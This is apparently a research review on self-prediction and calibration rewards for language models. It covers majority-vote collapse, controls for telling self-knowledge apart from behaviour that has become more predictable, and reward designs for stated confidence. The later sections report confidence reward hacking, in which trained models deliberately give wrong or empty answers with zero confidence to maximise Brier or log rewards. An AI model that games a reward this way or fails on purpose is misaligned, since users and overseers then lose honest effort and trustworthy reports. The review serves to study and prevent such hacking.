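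Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can work well for a while, because that answer is often right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, this way, using a majority vote over 32 answers per problem. At its best, the training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. On DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. After 1,200 updates, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text.

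The collapsed model shows that a model can have one kind of predictability without the other. Its final answer no longer depended on the prompt, but the text around the answer had become almost random. The reward applied only to the final answer, so only that part had to be predictable.

Other rewards use the model's probabilities instead of a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines self-certainty as how far the model's probabilities for the next piece of text are from being spread evenly over its whole vocabulary. A related reward is the negative entropy of those probabilities. The study tested five rewards based on agreement or certainty under varied training settings. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 updates. When they collapsed, models rewarded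 for the probability of their whole response tended to write very short ones, while models rewarded for low entropy often padded theirs with repeated text.

He et al. also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, the training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, it changed whether the preferred answer was correct, and one of the examples they describe went from correct to incorrect. We would expect this if the reward mostly reduces variety and adds little knowledge.

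### Why one answer spreads to every question

The table above explains why a model would settle on one answer to each question, but not why it would give the same answer to all of them. The number of training problems seems to matter. He et al. found that majority-vote training was stable for 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a simple mathematical model. Each problem has its own adjustable preference for an answer, and one shared setting shifts the answers to all problems in the same direction, for example toward the number 1. In each round of training, a single problem's preference gets a small share of the updates, but every update can move the shared setting. So a small accidental shift in the shared setting grows while the answers to most problems are still unsettled. With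 more problems, the individual preferences take longer to settle, which gives the shift more time to outweigh them.

Ding tested this in a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Removing the shared setting prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than predicting a collapse every time.

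Developers can slow the process by rewarding the model for keeping its answers varied. But *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) includes a proof that if such a reward treats all answers alike, it preserves their order from most to least likely. The reward can keep the right answer among the model's responses, but it can't make that answer the majority if a wrong one already is. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that more elaborate safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

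Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse in two ways. The first was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which kept the model stable for three passes through the data. They suggest that on hard problems, a model can become consistent more easily than it can learn the solution. The second was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, so the model could no longer raise its reward by moving all its answers toward a new target.

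These results support the premise that reinforcement learning can easily find ways to reduce variety. They are weaker evidence about self-prediction rewards, because a model can increase an agreement reward only by making its answers more alike, whereas it could also increase a self-prediction reward by learning to predict itself better.

### A model that predicts its own success

One recent method does reward a language model for predicting itself. Kim, Jang and Yang (2026), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, call it MAPR. For each mathematics problem, the model writes 16 solutions, which earn the usual reward for correctness. In eight separate responses, it predicts how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be, and which mathematical concepts will be useful. Each prediction's reward is the average of three scores:

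- The success score is 0.01^|p − p̂|, where p is the fraction of the 16 solutions that are correct and p̂ is the predicted fraction.
- The length score is 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise.
- The concept score is the share of the predicted concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

The success score favors a model that always or never solves a problem. Such a model can score 1, while one that solves the problem half the time averages at most about 0.67, even if it predicts that rate correctly, because results vary by chance across the 16 attempts. The length score can instead favor varied lengths, because a wider range of correct lengths is easier to hit.

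However, the prediction reward applies only to the predictions, so it can affect the solutions only through the shared weights. That makes MAPR a mild test of the argument, since it leaves out the most direct way to influence behavior, which is to reward solutions for being easy to predict.

Kim and colleagues report higher accuracy than with the correctness reward alone. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model.

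| Model size (parameters) | One attempt, correctness only | One attempt, MAPR | Best of eight, correctness only | Best of eight, MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.5% | 49.5% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| 8 billion | 51.2% | 55.7% | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| 14 billion | 56.8% | 60.6% | 72.6% | 76.2% |

"Best of eight" is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right. If the attempts had become identical, this figure would have fallen to the accuracy of a single attempt. The gap between the two stays at about 16 to 18 percentage points with or without MAPR, so there is no sign that the model's answers became much less varied.

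The predictions also seem to have moved toward the behavior, at least at first. The model greatly overestimated its success rate at the start. Its predicted rate then fell sharply over the first 80 updates and came to match the actual rate, which was rising.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether the model's behavior became more predictable. They could have checked whether solution lengths became more uniform, whether success rates moved toward 0% or 100%, or whether a predictor that never consults the model also became more accurate. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the improvement in prediction came from self-knowledge. The next section describes a control that subtracts the part due to more predictable behavior.

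### What predictability is worth

Predictability can be desirable in deployed models. If a model behaves the same way each time, testers can learn more from a limited number of trials, and users can rely on its answers staying the same. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks trained to predict themselves may also be easier for human overseers and other AI systems to predict, although they did not test this.

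These are real benefits, but developers can get some of them without a self-prediction reward. Setting a model to always write the most probable text removes nearly all of its randomness. The model's output still depends on the prompt, and developers can reverse the setting at any time.

Training away the randomness is harder to undo, and variety is often useful. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and we can reliably check its answers. Eight independent attempts give it an 83% chance of finding the right answer at least once. If training makes it always give its most common wrong answer, that chance falls to zero. Someone who asks for ten story ideas also gets little from ten versions of the same idea.

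It is usually worse when a model's answers stop depending on the prompt. A model that recommends the same medicine whatever allergies the patient mentions is predictable but dangerous. We want models to be predictable in some ways, such as always refusing to help build a weapon, and responsive to details in others. A general reward for accurate self-prediction favors predictability in both cases.

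A model that becomes predictable in training also may not be predictable in new situations. A model that learned to open every story with "Once" might still vary the first lines of its poems, because the training didn't require those to be the same. He et al. found that training on 32 problems made a model very consistent on those problems but changed its overall behavior much less than training on 512. Even when the majority answers to the 32 problems were almost all wrong, the model's accuracy on a separate competition improved.

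The collapse described above spread to every mathematics problem, but not necessarily to other subjects. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that had collapsed under majority voting in mathematics performed about as well as before on tests of programming and general knowledge. The likely reason is that the training had mainly corrupted the format of the final answer. A safety tester therefore can't assume that a model that became predictable on the training prompts will be predictable on prompts unlike them.

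## Telling self-knowledge from increased predictability

Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behavior usually raises its accuracy. This may be because the model has learned about itself or because its behavior has become easier to predict. Researchers have tried several controls to separate these explanations, and each rules out something different.

### A second model with the same training

Binder and colleagues compared how well each model predicted itself with how well a second model predicted it. They fine-tuned Llama 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to predict itself. Then they recorded the fine-tuned Llama's behavior and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about that behavior. If Llama had learned only the patterns in its training examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have learned them too. They also repeated the comparison with the two models'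 roles swapped. The table gives accuracy on kinds of tasks absent from the training.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More data didn't close the gap. In a separate test with up to 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama never rose above 35.2%. However, the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

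The comparison also controls for some kinds of increased predictability. If fine-tuning had taught Llama to continue every list by repeating its last item, Llama could easily predict itself. GPT-4o could also easily predict Llama, because it was trained on examples from Llama after the change. Any regularity that an observer can learn from examples should help both models.

The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't control for changes that only Llama can anticipate. If fine-tuning had pulled Llama's behavior toward its own guesses about particular prompts, Llama would predict that behavior well, while GPT-4o would have no access to the guesses. Nothing in the experiment suggests this happened, and the training used fixed records of past behavior, so it didn't reward Llama for acting on its guesses. But the comparison alone can't rule it out.

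### Predictions that follow a change in behavior

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behavior. These responses were answers to ordinary prompts, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. On other prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

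If GPT-4o had memorized facts about its old behavior, its predictions should have matched that behavior better than the new one. They matched the new behavior better, which suggests that they depend on whatever currently produces the behavior. The size of the difference varied a lot between questions. Predictions of the first word of a response matched the new behavior 43.6% of the time and the old behavior 22.5%, but predictions of the third character matched 24.9% and 18.3% of the time. The effect was also weaker in Llama 70B and GPT-3.5.

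Another possible explanation is that the second round of fine-tuning made GPT-4o's behavior less varied, so even crude guesses would match the new behavior more often than the old. Binder and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the models' responses. To adjust for this, they removed responses until guessing the most common answer was equally accurate for the old and new behavior. The result barely changed, at 36.3% for the new behavior and 21.3% for the old.

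They don't say how far the entropy had fallen, and they show adjusted figures only for this experiment, not for GPT-4o's original improvement from 32.6% to 49.4%. Each of those figures compares the model's predictions with its behavior at the same stage, first before training and then after. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model giving less varied responses.

Two behaviors with the same entropy can still differ in how hard they are to predict, because one simple rule can produce varied answers. Training a second model on the behavior would reveal such a rule, but comparing entropies would not.

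### What untrained models know about themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* tests knowledge of general tendencies instead of single responses. The researchers used nine evaluations, each measuring how often a model does something under various conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, with each exam subject as a separate condition. They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

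Their outside predictor for each model is the average measured behavior of the other models under the same condition. The table shows correlations averaged over all evaluations and models.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
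| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior (the outside predictor) | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.24 is not good evidence of even modest self-knowledge, because the models did at least as well when the researchers asked them about AI agents in general. If the original predictions had relied on knowledge of the particular model, removing that model from the question should have made them worse.

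A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself, so the researchers rewrote the instructions in the third person, with no "you" before the test question. In this version, asking about the model and asking about a typical assistant gave nearly identical correlations, 0.37 and 0.38. The first-person question does change the level of the answer. When models had only a description of the situation, they estimated rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general.

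Comparing a model's answers with those of other models tests whether its self-description fits that model better than it fits the others. In the table, the average of the other models' answers predicts a model's behavior better than its own answers do, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because averaging cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which used each model's answers separately, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models, so the self-descriptions were almost interchangeable.

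The outside predictor measures how much accuracy is available without any information about the model. It did well because models have a lot in common, such as finding the same exam subjects hard. A self-prediction doesn't have to beat it to contain self-knowledge. The researchers instead use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)².

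Here r is the outside predictor's correlation with the model's behavior, and c is the correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. Estimates of the share range from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where there is almost nothing model-specific to know, to about 0.97 for some tests where models act as customer-service agents. A failure of self-prediction means much more on those customer-service tests than on exam accuracy. The share is also large on DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions about people, so it is a reasonable place to look for self-knowledge acquired in training.

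### Training on a behavioral record

The researchers then tried to teach self-knowledge to Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They built three kinds of training data from each model's measured behavior.

- **Rates.** The model sees several example questions of one kind and states how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct response is its measured rate, such as 83.
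- **Deviations.** The examples have the same format, but the model states how many more or fewer times it would say "yes" than a typical language model, such as −17.
- **Single responses.** The model sees one prompt and predicts a property of its response, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. This set has 30,000 examples.

To test the first kind of training, the researchers used the models' tendency to agree. Some questions are phrased so that answering "yes" affirms a behavior, and others so that answering "no" affirms the same behavior. The agreement gap is how much more often a model affirms the behavior when doing so requires a "yes". Models differ widely in this gap, so knowing what a typical model does helps little in predicting a particular model's gap.

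After training, the researchers measured each model's gap again, a step called re-elicitation. Otherwise, they could only have compared the new predictions with the old behavior, and a model that had perfectly memorized its old behavior would have scored perfectly even if it no longer behaved that way. The table shows correlations for 40 question categories not used in training. Behavioral drift is how far training moved the gap.

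| Model | Behavioral drift | Old predictions and old behavior | New predictions and old behavior | New predictions and new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

All four models predicted their current behavior better after training. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behavior barely changed, so their predictions correlated about equally well with their old and new behavior. Qwen's and Llama's behavior changed more, and the two correlations differed by 0.10 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama.

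The differences go in opposite directions, however. The researchers write that Llama's tuned model partly describes its old behavior, but in their table its predictions fit the new behavior much better. Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain Llama's result, because the researchers measured its new behavior on a smaller sample than its old behavior, which they note makes 0.934 a conservative estimate.

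### Did the behavior move toward the predictions?

If the table is right, Llama's result is surprising, because its training data recorded its old behavior but its predictions ended up closer to its new behavior. The pattern across categories must have changed in a way that fit the predictions better, since the correlation would have stayed the same if the gap had grown by the same amount in every category.

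Llama's behavior may have moved toward its predictions, which would make them partly self-fulfilling. Training it to state that it would answer "yes" 83 times out of 100 could also make it more likely to answer "yes" to such questions. This is an inference from the table, and the researchers don't claim it.

Alternatively, Llama's predictions may have followed the changes that training made to its answers, much as GPT-4o's predictions followed its behavior in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Training might also have simplified the answers and predictions in the same way, for instance by making both depend on the same few features of a question.

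The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They cover three of the four possible pairings of old and new predictions with old and new behavior, but omit the correlation between Llama's old predictions and its new behavior. If that correlation were well above 0.463, it would suggest the behavior had moved toward what Llama predicted before the training.

A more direct test would train a copy of Llama on false records, such as another model's rates. If the copy's behavior moved toward the false rates, learning to state a rate must change the behavior. If it moved no closer to them than the behavior of a copy trained on unrelated text did, the self-fulfilling explanation would look much less likely.

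### Subtracting the outside predictor

When researchers score predictions against a fixed record of behavior, training can't improve the score by changing the behavior. Re-eliciting the behavior after training ensures that the predictions and the behavior come from the same model, but it also lets training raise the score by making the behavior more predictable. *Strangers to Themselves* therefore checks whether the outside predictor also improved.

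On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.218 after training on rates. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.126. The other models hadn't changed, so apart from measurement noise, Llama must have become more like them. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves a gain of 0.092 that Llama's greater similarity to other models doesn't explain.

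| Model and training data | Gain in self-report | Gain in outside predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates | 0.218 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| Gemma, rates | 0.408 | 0.119 | 0.289 |
| Qwen, rates | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek, rates | 0.040 | −0.095 | 0.135 |
| Llama, deviations | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.108 |
| Gemma, deviations | 0.635 | 0.232 | 0.403 |
| DeepSeek, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

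The researchers also ran this check on the Llama model they had trained on single responses. Its self-reports on DiscrimEval had improved too, but the subtraction removed almost all of the gain, which means that nearly all of it came from the model's behavior becoming more typical.

Gemma provides the best evidence that training can teach a model something about itself. The evidence from Llama and Qwen is weak because their gains are reported without confidence intervals, and a fuller table in the same appendix leaves out their DiscrimEval results because the measured behavior was too noisy to score. Even Gemma's improvement was narrow. After the same training on rates, the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior on the sycophancy evaluation fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

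### What the subtraction can't settle

A model's self-reports can become more accurate because the model has learned what is typical of AI models. The subtraction removes the effect of the model behaving more typically, but not the effect of its reports describing more typical behavior.

| Correlation | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report and behavior | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
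| Outside predictor and behavior | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Self-report and outside predictor | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The difference between the gains is 0.28, close to Gemma's 0.289. But the self-report in this example never contains information that the outside predictor lacks. Its correlation with the behavior is exactly what a noisy copy of the outside predictor would have (0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 before training and 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 afterwards).

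A partial correlation would reveal this, because it measures how well the self-report tracks the behavior after accounting for the outside predictor. Here it is zero both times. For the untrained models, *Strangers to Themselves* reports average partial correlations of 0.04 for direct self-reports, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.12 when the model sees the exact questions. For the trained models, it reports only the subtraction. Training on deviations makes a purely typical report less likely, since a model can't learn to report how it differs from other models by stating what they have in common. This is a reason to take Gemma's 0.403 more seriously than its 0.289.

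The outside predictor can also miss increased predictability, because it measures only how typical the behavior is. Suppose a model starts approving every application in half of the categories and rejecting all the others, in a pattern that no other model shares. Its behavior is now very easy to describe, but the outside predictor becomes less accurate. Subtracting its score then makes this decline look like extra self-knowledge. Something similar may have affected DeepSeek's result after training on rates. Its self-reports improved by only 0.040, and most of the 0.135 difference comes from the outside predictor's decline. The researchers call one of Llama's results uninterpretable because the outside predictor's correlation had fallen from 0.70 to 0.53.

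Training a second model on the new behavior, as Binder and colleagues did, would help here, because the second model could learn the unusual pattern from examples. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that the average of other models is the stronger control, since a second model can learn only a limited amount from a finite set of examples. But the two controls are complementary, because the average reveals knowledge about AI models in general and the second model reveals simple habits peculiar to one model.

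Finally, a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that understates every rate by 20 percentage points can still have a correlation of 1 between its predicted and actual rates. That error may matter more than the ranking of the conditions to a developer who wants to know how often a model will misuse a tool.

### Single responses and general tendencies

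Training on single responses did improve accuracy on single responses. The table compares each model's accuracy on that task with the average correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies.

| Model | Single-response accuracy, before | After | Self-report correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
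| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Llama's 73.6% accuracy is well above the 43.2% it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. But its reports about how it tends to behave barely improved. The paper gives no second-model comparison for this task, so we can't tell how much of the rise in accuracy came from Llama's responses becoming more predictable.

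The researchers offer an interpretation of the split. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activations already contain information about the response it will give, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. But they suggest that no single prompt produces activations that contain the model's average behavior over hundreds of situations, so training can only teach it to associate certain kinds of questions with certain numbers. Researchers could test this by checking whether they can read a model's general rates from its activations while it answers.

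This would make the two papers' results compatible. Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage mostly for short properties of a single response, such as its first word. Most of their models couldn't beat the most-common-answer baseline at predicting the length of a response or the name of a story's main character. Training also didn't make GPT-4o noticeably better at telling whether its answers were correct, or whether a user's stated opinion had swayed it. Many safety questions are about tendencies of this kind.

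### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

More recently, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) train models to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change their behavior, a task that lies between predicting single responses and predicting general tendencies. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because of the parameter names. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

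An automated pipeline finds thousands of such cases. One AI model looks for unexpected behavior in another model's responses, edits the prompt to test possible explanations, and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. The researchers discard the cases in between.

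They trained two models on the results, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Each training example paired one of the model's own conversations with a yes-or-no question about whether a certain edit would have changed the model's behavior. The smaller model had about 37,000 examples and the larger had 40,000, split equally between the two answers. Both models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits in new cases. They also became better at judging whether removing a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, would have changed their answer, a task the training didn't include.

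Karvonen and colleagues found the training useful, but saw no sign that the models were using special access to themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on data about itself and on data about the other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the question, also did about as well as the two trained Qwen models on new cases.

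The paper's main text doesn't report measuring the models' behavior again after training. It appears to score the trained models against experiments run on the original ones. If so, the improvement can't come from more predictable behavior, because the outcomes were fixed in advance. But the scores also don't show whether the predictions describe the trained models. If training made Qwen3-8B less sensitive to hints, for example, the trained model might still correctly report that a hint had swayed the original, even though the same hint would no longer sway the trained model.

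The researchers knew that training could change the behavior. An appendix describes using KL regularization to preserve it, which penalizes a model during training when its output probabilities move away from the original ones. A direct check would be to rerun the original and edited prompts on the trained model and score its predictions against both the old and new outcomes.

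## Answering wrongly on purpose to be right about it

When a model states its confidence in an answer, it is predicting its own success. Like other self-predictions, this one is easiest to get right when the outcome is certain. A model often can't guarantee a right answer, but it can always give a wrong one on purpose, by writing "I don't know", a random number or nothing, and then accurately report 0% confidence.

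Confidence reward hacking means that a model answers wrongly or gives up on purpose, reporting low confidence, because that scores better than an honest attempt. "On purpose" doesn't imply a plan here, since reinforcement learning can produce the habit without one.

### A certain failure against an uncertain attempt

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and its only reward is the Brier reward for its confidence. If it tries its best and states 30%, it earns −0.21 on average. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0%, it earns 0 every time, the highest Brier reward possible. Even a model with a 95% chance of being right does slightly better by failing on purpose, because trying its best and stating 95% earns about −0.05 on average.

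When Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained for correctness alone and trained it further on the Brier reward, its HotpotQA accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Since every answer was wrong, this earned it a perfect Brier score and a calibration error of zero.

Tan and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family. They trained it on four sets of questions with either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward for its answers and confidence. Its accuracy ended at 0.03% or less on every set.

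### How much a right answer has to earn

The obvious remedy is to reward right answers as well. Let L be the reward for a right answer. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence q when the answer is right, and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier score, these penalties are (1 − q)² and q². A model that has probability p of being right, and says so honestly, earns on average

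W(p) = Lp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

We want W to rise with p, so that a better chance of being right always means a higher reward. When p increases a little, two things change. Some wrong answers become right, and each of these gains L but swaps the penalty S(p, 0) for S(p, 1). The model also states a slightly higher confidence, but this has no first-order effect on the reward. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report already minimizes the expected penalty, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The slope is therefore

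W′(p) = L − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The bracketed term is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at the same stated confidence. It is positive when the stated confidence is low, because a right answer then contradicts it. L must be at least as large as this extra penalty at every p.

For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so L = 1 is just enough. The best expected reward is then W(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model with a 30% chance now gets an expected reward of 0.09 by trying and 0 by failing on purpose.

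If we double the Brier term and leave L at 1, we get W(p) = p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 1/2, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. More generally, if the Brier term has a weight k greater than 1, deliberate failure gives more reward whenever p is below 1 − 1/k.

For the log score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite L can offset it for every p. With L = 1, the model scores higher by failing on purpose on questions where its chance of answering correctly is below about 65%. With L = 5, the threshold drops to about 1.8%.

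The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. A deliberate failure with 0% confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
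| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

### RLCR's guarantee

RLCR uses the reward in the third column. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. They show that other proper scoring rules can give the same guarantee if the extra penalty for being right has an upper limit and L is at least as large as that limit.

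The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question normally requires two of the original paragraphs. They supplied both for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model could therefore answer many of the questions only from memory or by guessing, and the incentive to give up should be strongest on these. It wrote 32 responses to each question, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level.

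The model trained with RLCR was about as accurate as the one trained only for correctness. Its HotpotQA accuracy was 0.9 points lower, which is within the sampling error for a test of 1,000 questions, all with both paragraphs present. On mathematics problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, while correctness-only training reached 72.9% with a calibration error of 0.26. With RLCR, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B also stayed within a point of correctness-only training on HotpotQA.

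### The log version in a toy task and on real questions

To test the prediction about the log score, Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and has to guess the next draw and state its confidence. It may instead answer "−1", which is always wrong, with a confidence of 0.

With the Brier version of the reward, the model guessed correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the log version, it answered "−1" with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. This follows from the formula, because an honest guess with a 34% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average under the log version, while "−1" earns 0.

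The game made hacking easy to discover, though. Training can reinforce a strategy only after the model has tried it, and the prompt told the model that it could answer "−1" with confidence 0 if it was really unsure.

On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse. The model reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07, slightly worse than RLCR on both. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether hacking appears depends on the data and model size. But every test question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it, so the test would not have shown whether the model had learned to give up only when paragraphs were missing.

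### Three conditions for a reward that can't be hacked

Tan and colleagues consider a wider class of rewards, in which a right answer given with confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). The bonus for being right can then vary with the stated confidence. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
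- **Proper scoring.** For every chance p strictly between 0 and 1, the average reward pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q) is highest at q = p and nowhere else.
- **Best effort.** The best average reward, W(p) = pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), rises with p.

A reward is weakly non-hackable if it meets these conditions with ties allowed. Under the plain correctness reward, for example, a model never gains by failing, but it can state any confidence without losing reward. Tan and colleagues prove that the first condition follows from the second, so a developer has to check only two of the conditions.

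The third condition matters because a model can gain by failing on purpose only some of the time. With the doubled Brier term, for example, W is higher at 10% than at 20%. A model with a 20% chance of being right could try its best half the time, write gibberish the other half, and always state 10%. Its statement would be perfectly calibrated, and its average reward would rise from −0.12 to −0.08.

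Tan and colleagues then characterize every smooth reward that is weakly non-hackable. Such a reward must satisfy

h(q) = f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q, with h(q) ≤ 0 and f(0) ≥ g(0),

where f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as confidence approaches zero. If h is negative everywhere, the reward is strictly non-hackable.

The equation follows from requiring that an honest report earn the highest average reward. At q = p, a small change in the stated confidence must leave the average reward unchanged, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0. The sign of h ensures that f rises and g falls as confidence increases. The slope of W, f(p) − g(p), is therefore smallest at zero confidence, so the last inequality ensures best effort.

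A developer who already has a proper scoring rule needs to check only that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0. The reward with the doubled Brier term fails, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log score also fails, because a right answer earns negative infinity.

Another, more intuitive way to construct these rewards is based on a quiz from earlier work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

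The RLCR reward equals the total score from a series of such quizzes, all using the same question but with different thresholds t, and each weighted by 2(1 − t). The model answers in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence and declines in the others. If it overstates its confidence, it answers in quizzes where it expects to lose, and if it understates its confidence, it declines in quizzes where it expects to gain. Failing on purpose can't help, because a better chance of being right never lowers the best expected result in any quiz.

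### Which models gave up, and on which questions

Tan and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The four training datasets were the original HotpotQA, a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen sources removed from each question, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. The researchers trained only Qwen2.5-3B on all four. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty under five rewards, all of which include a reward for correctness.

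| Questions | Correctness only | With Brier (RLCR) | With doubled Brier | With log | With log at 0.19 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 62.7% |
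| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% | 42.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 65.4% |

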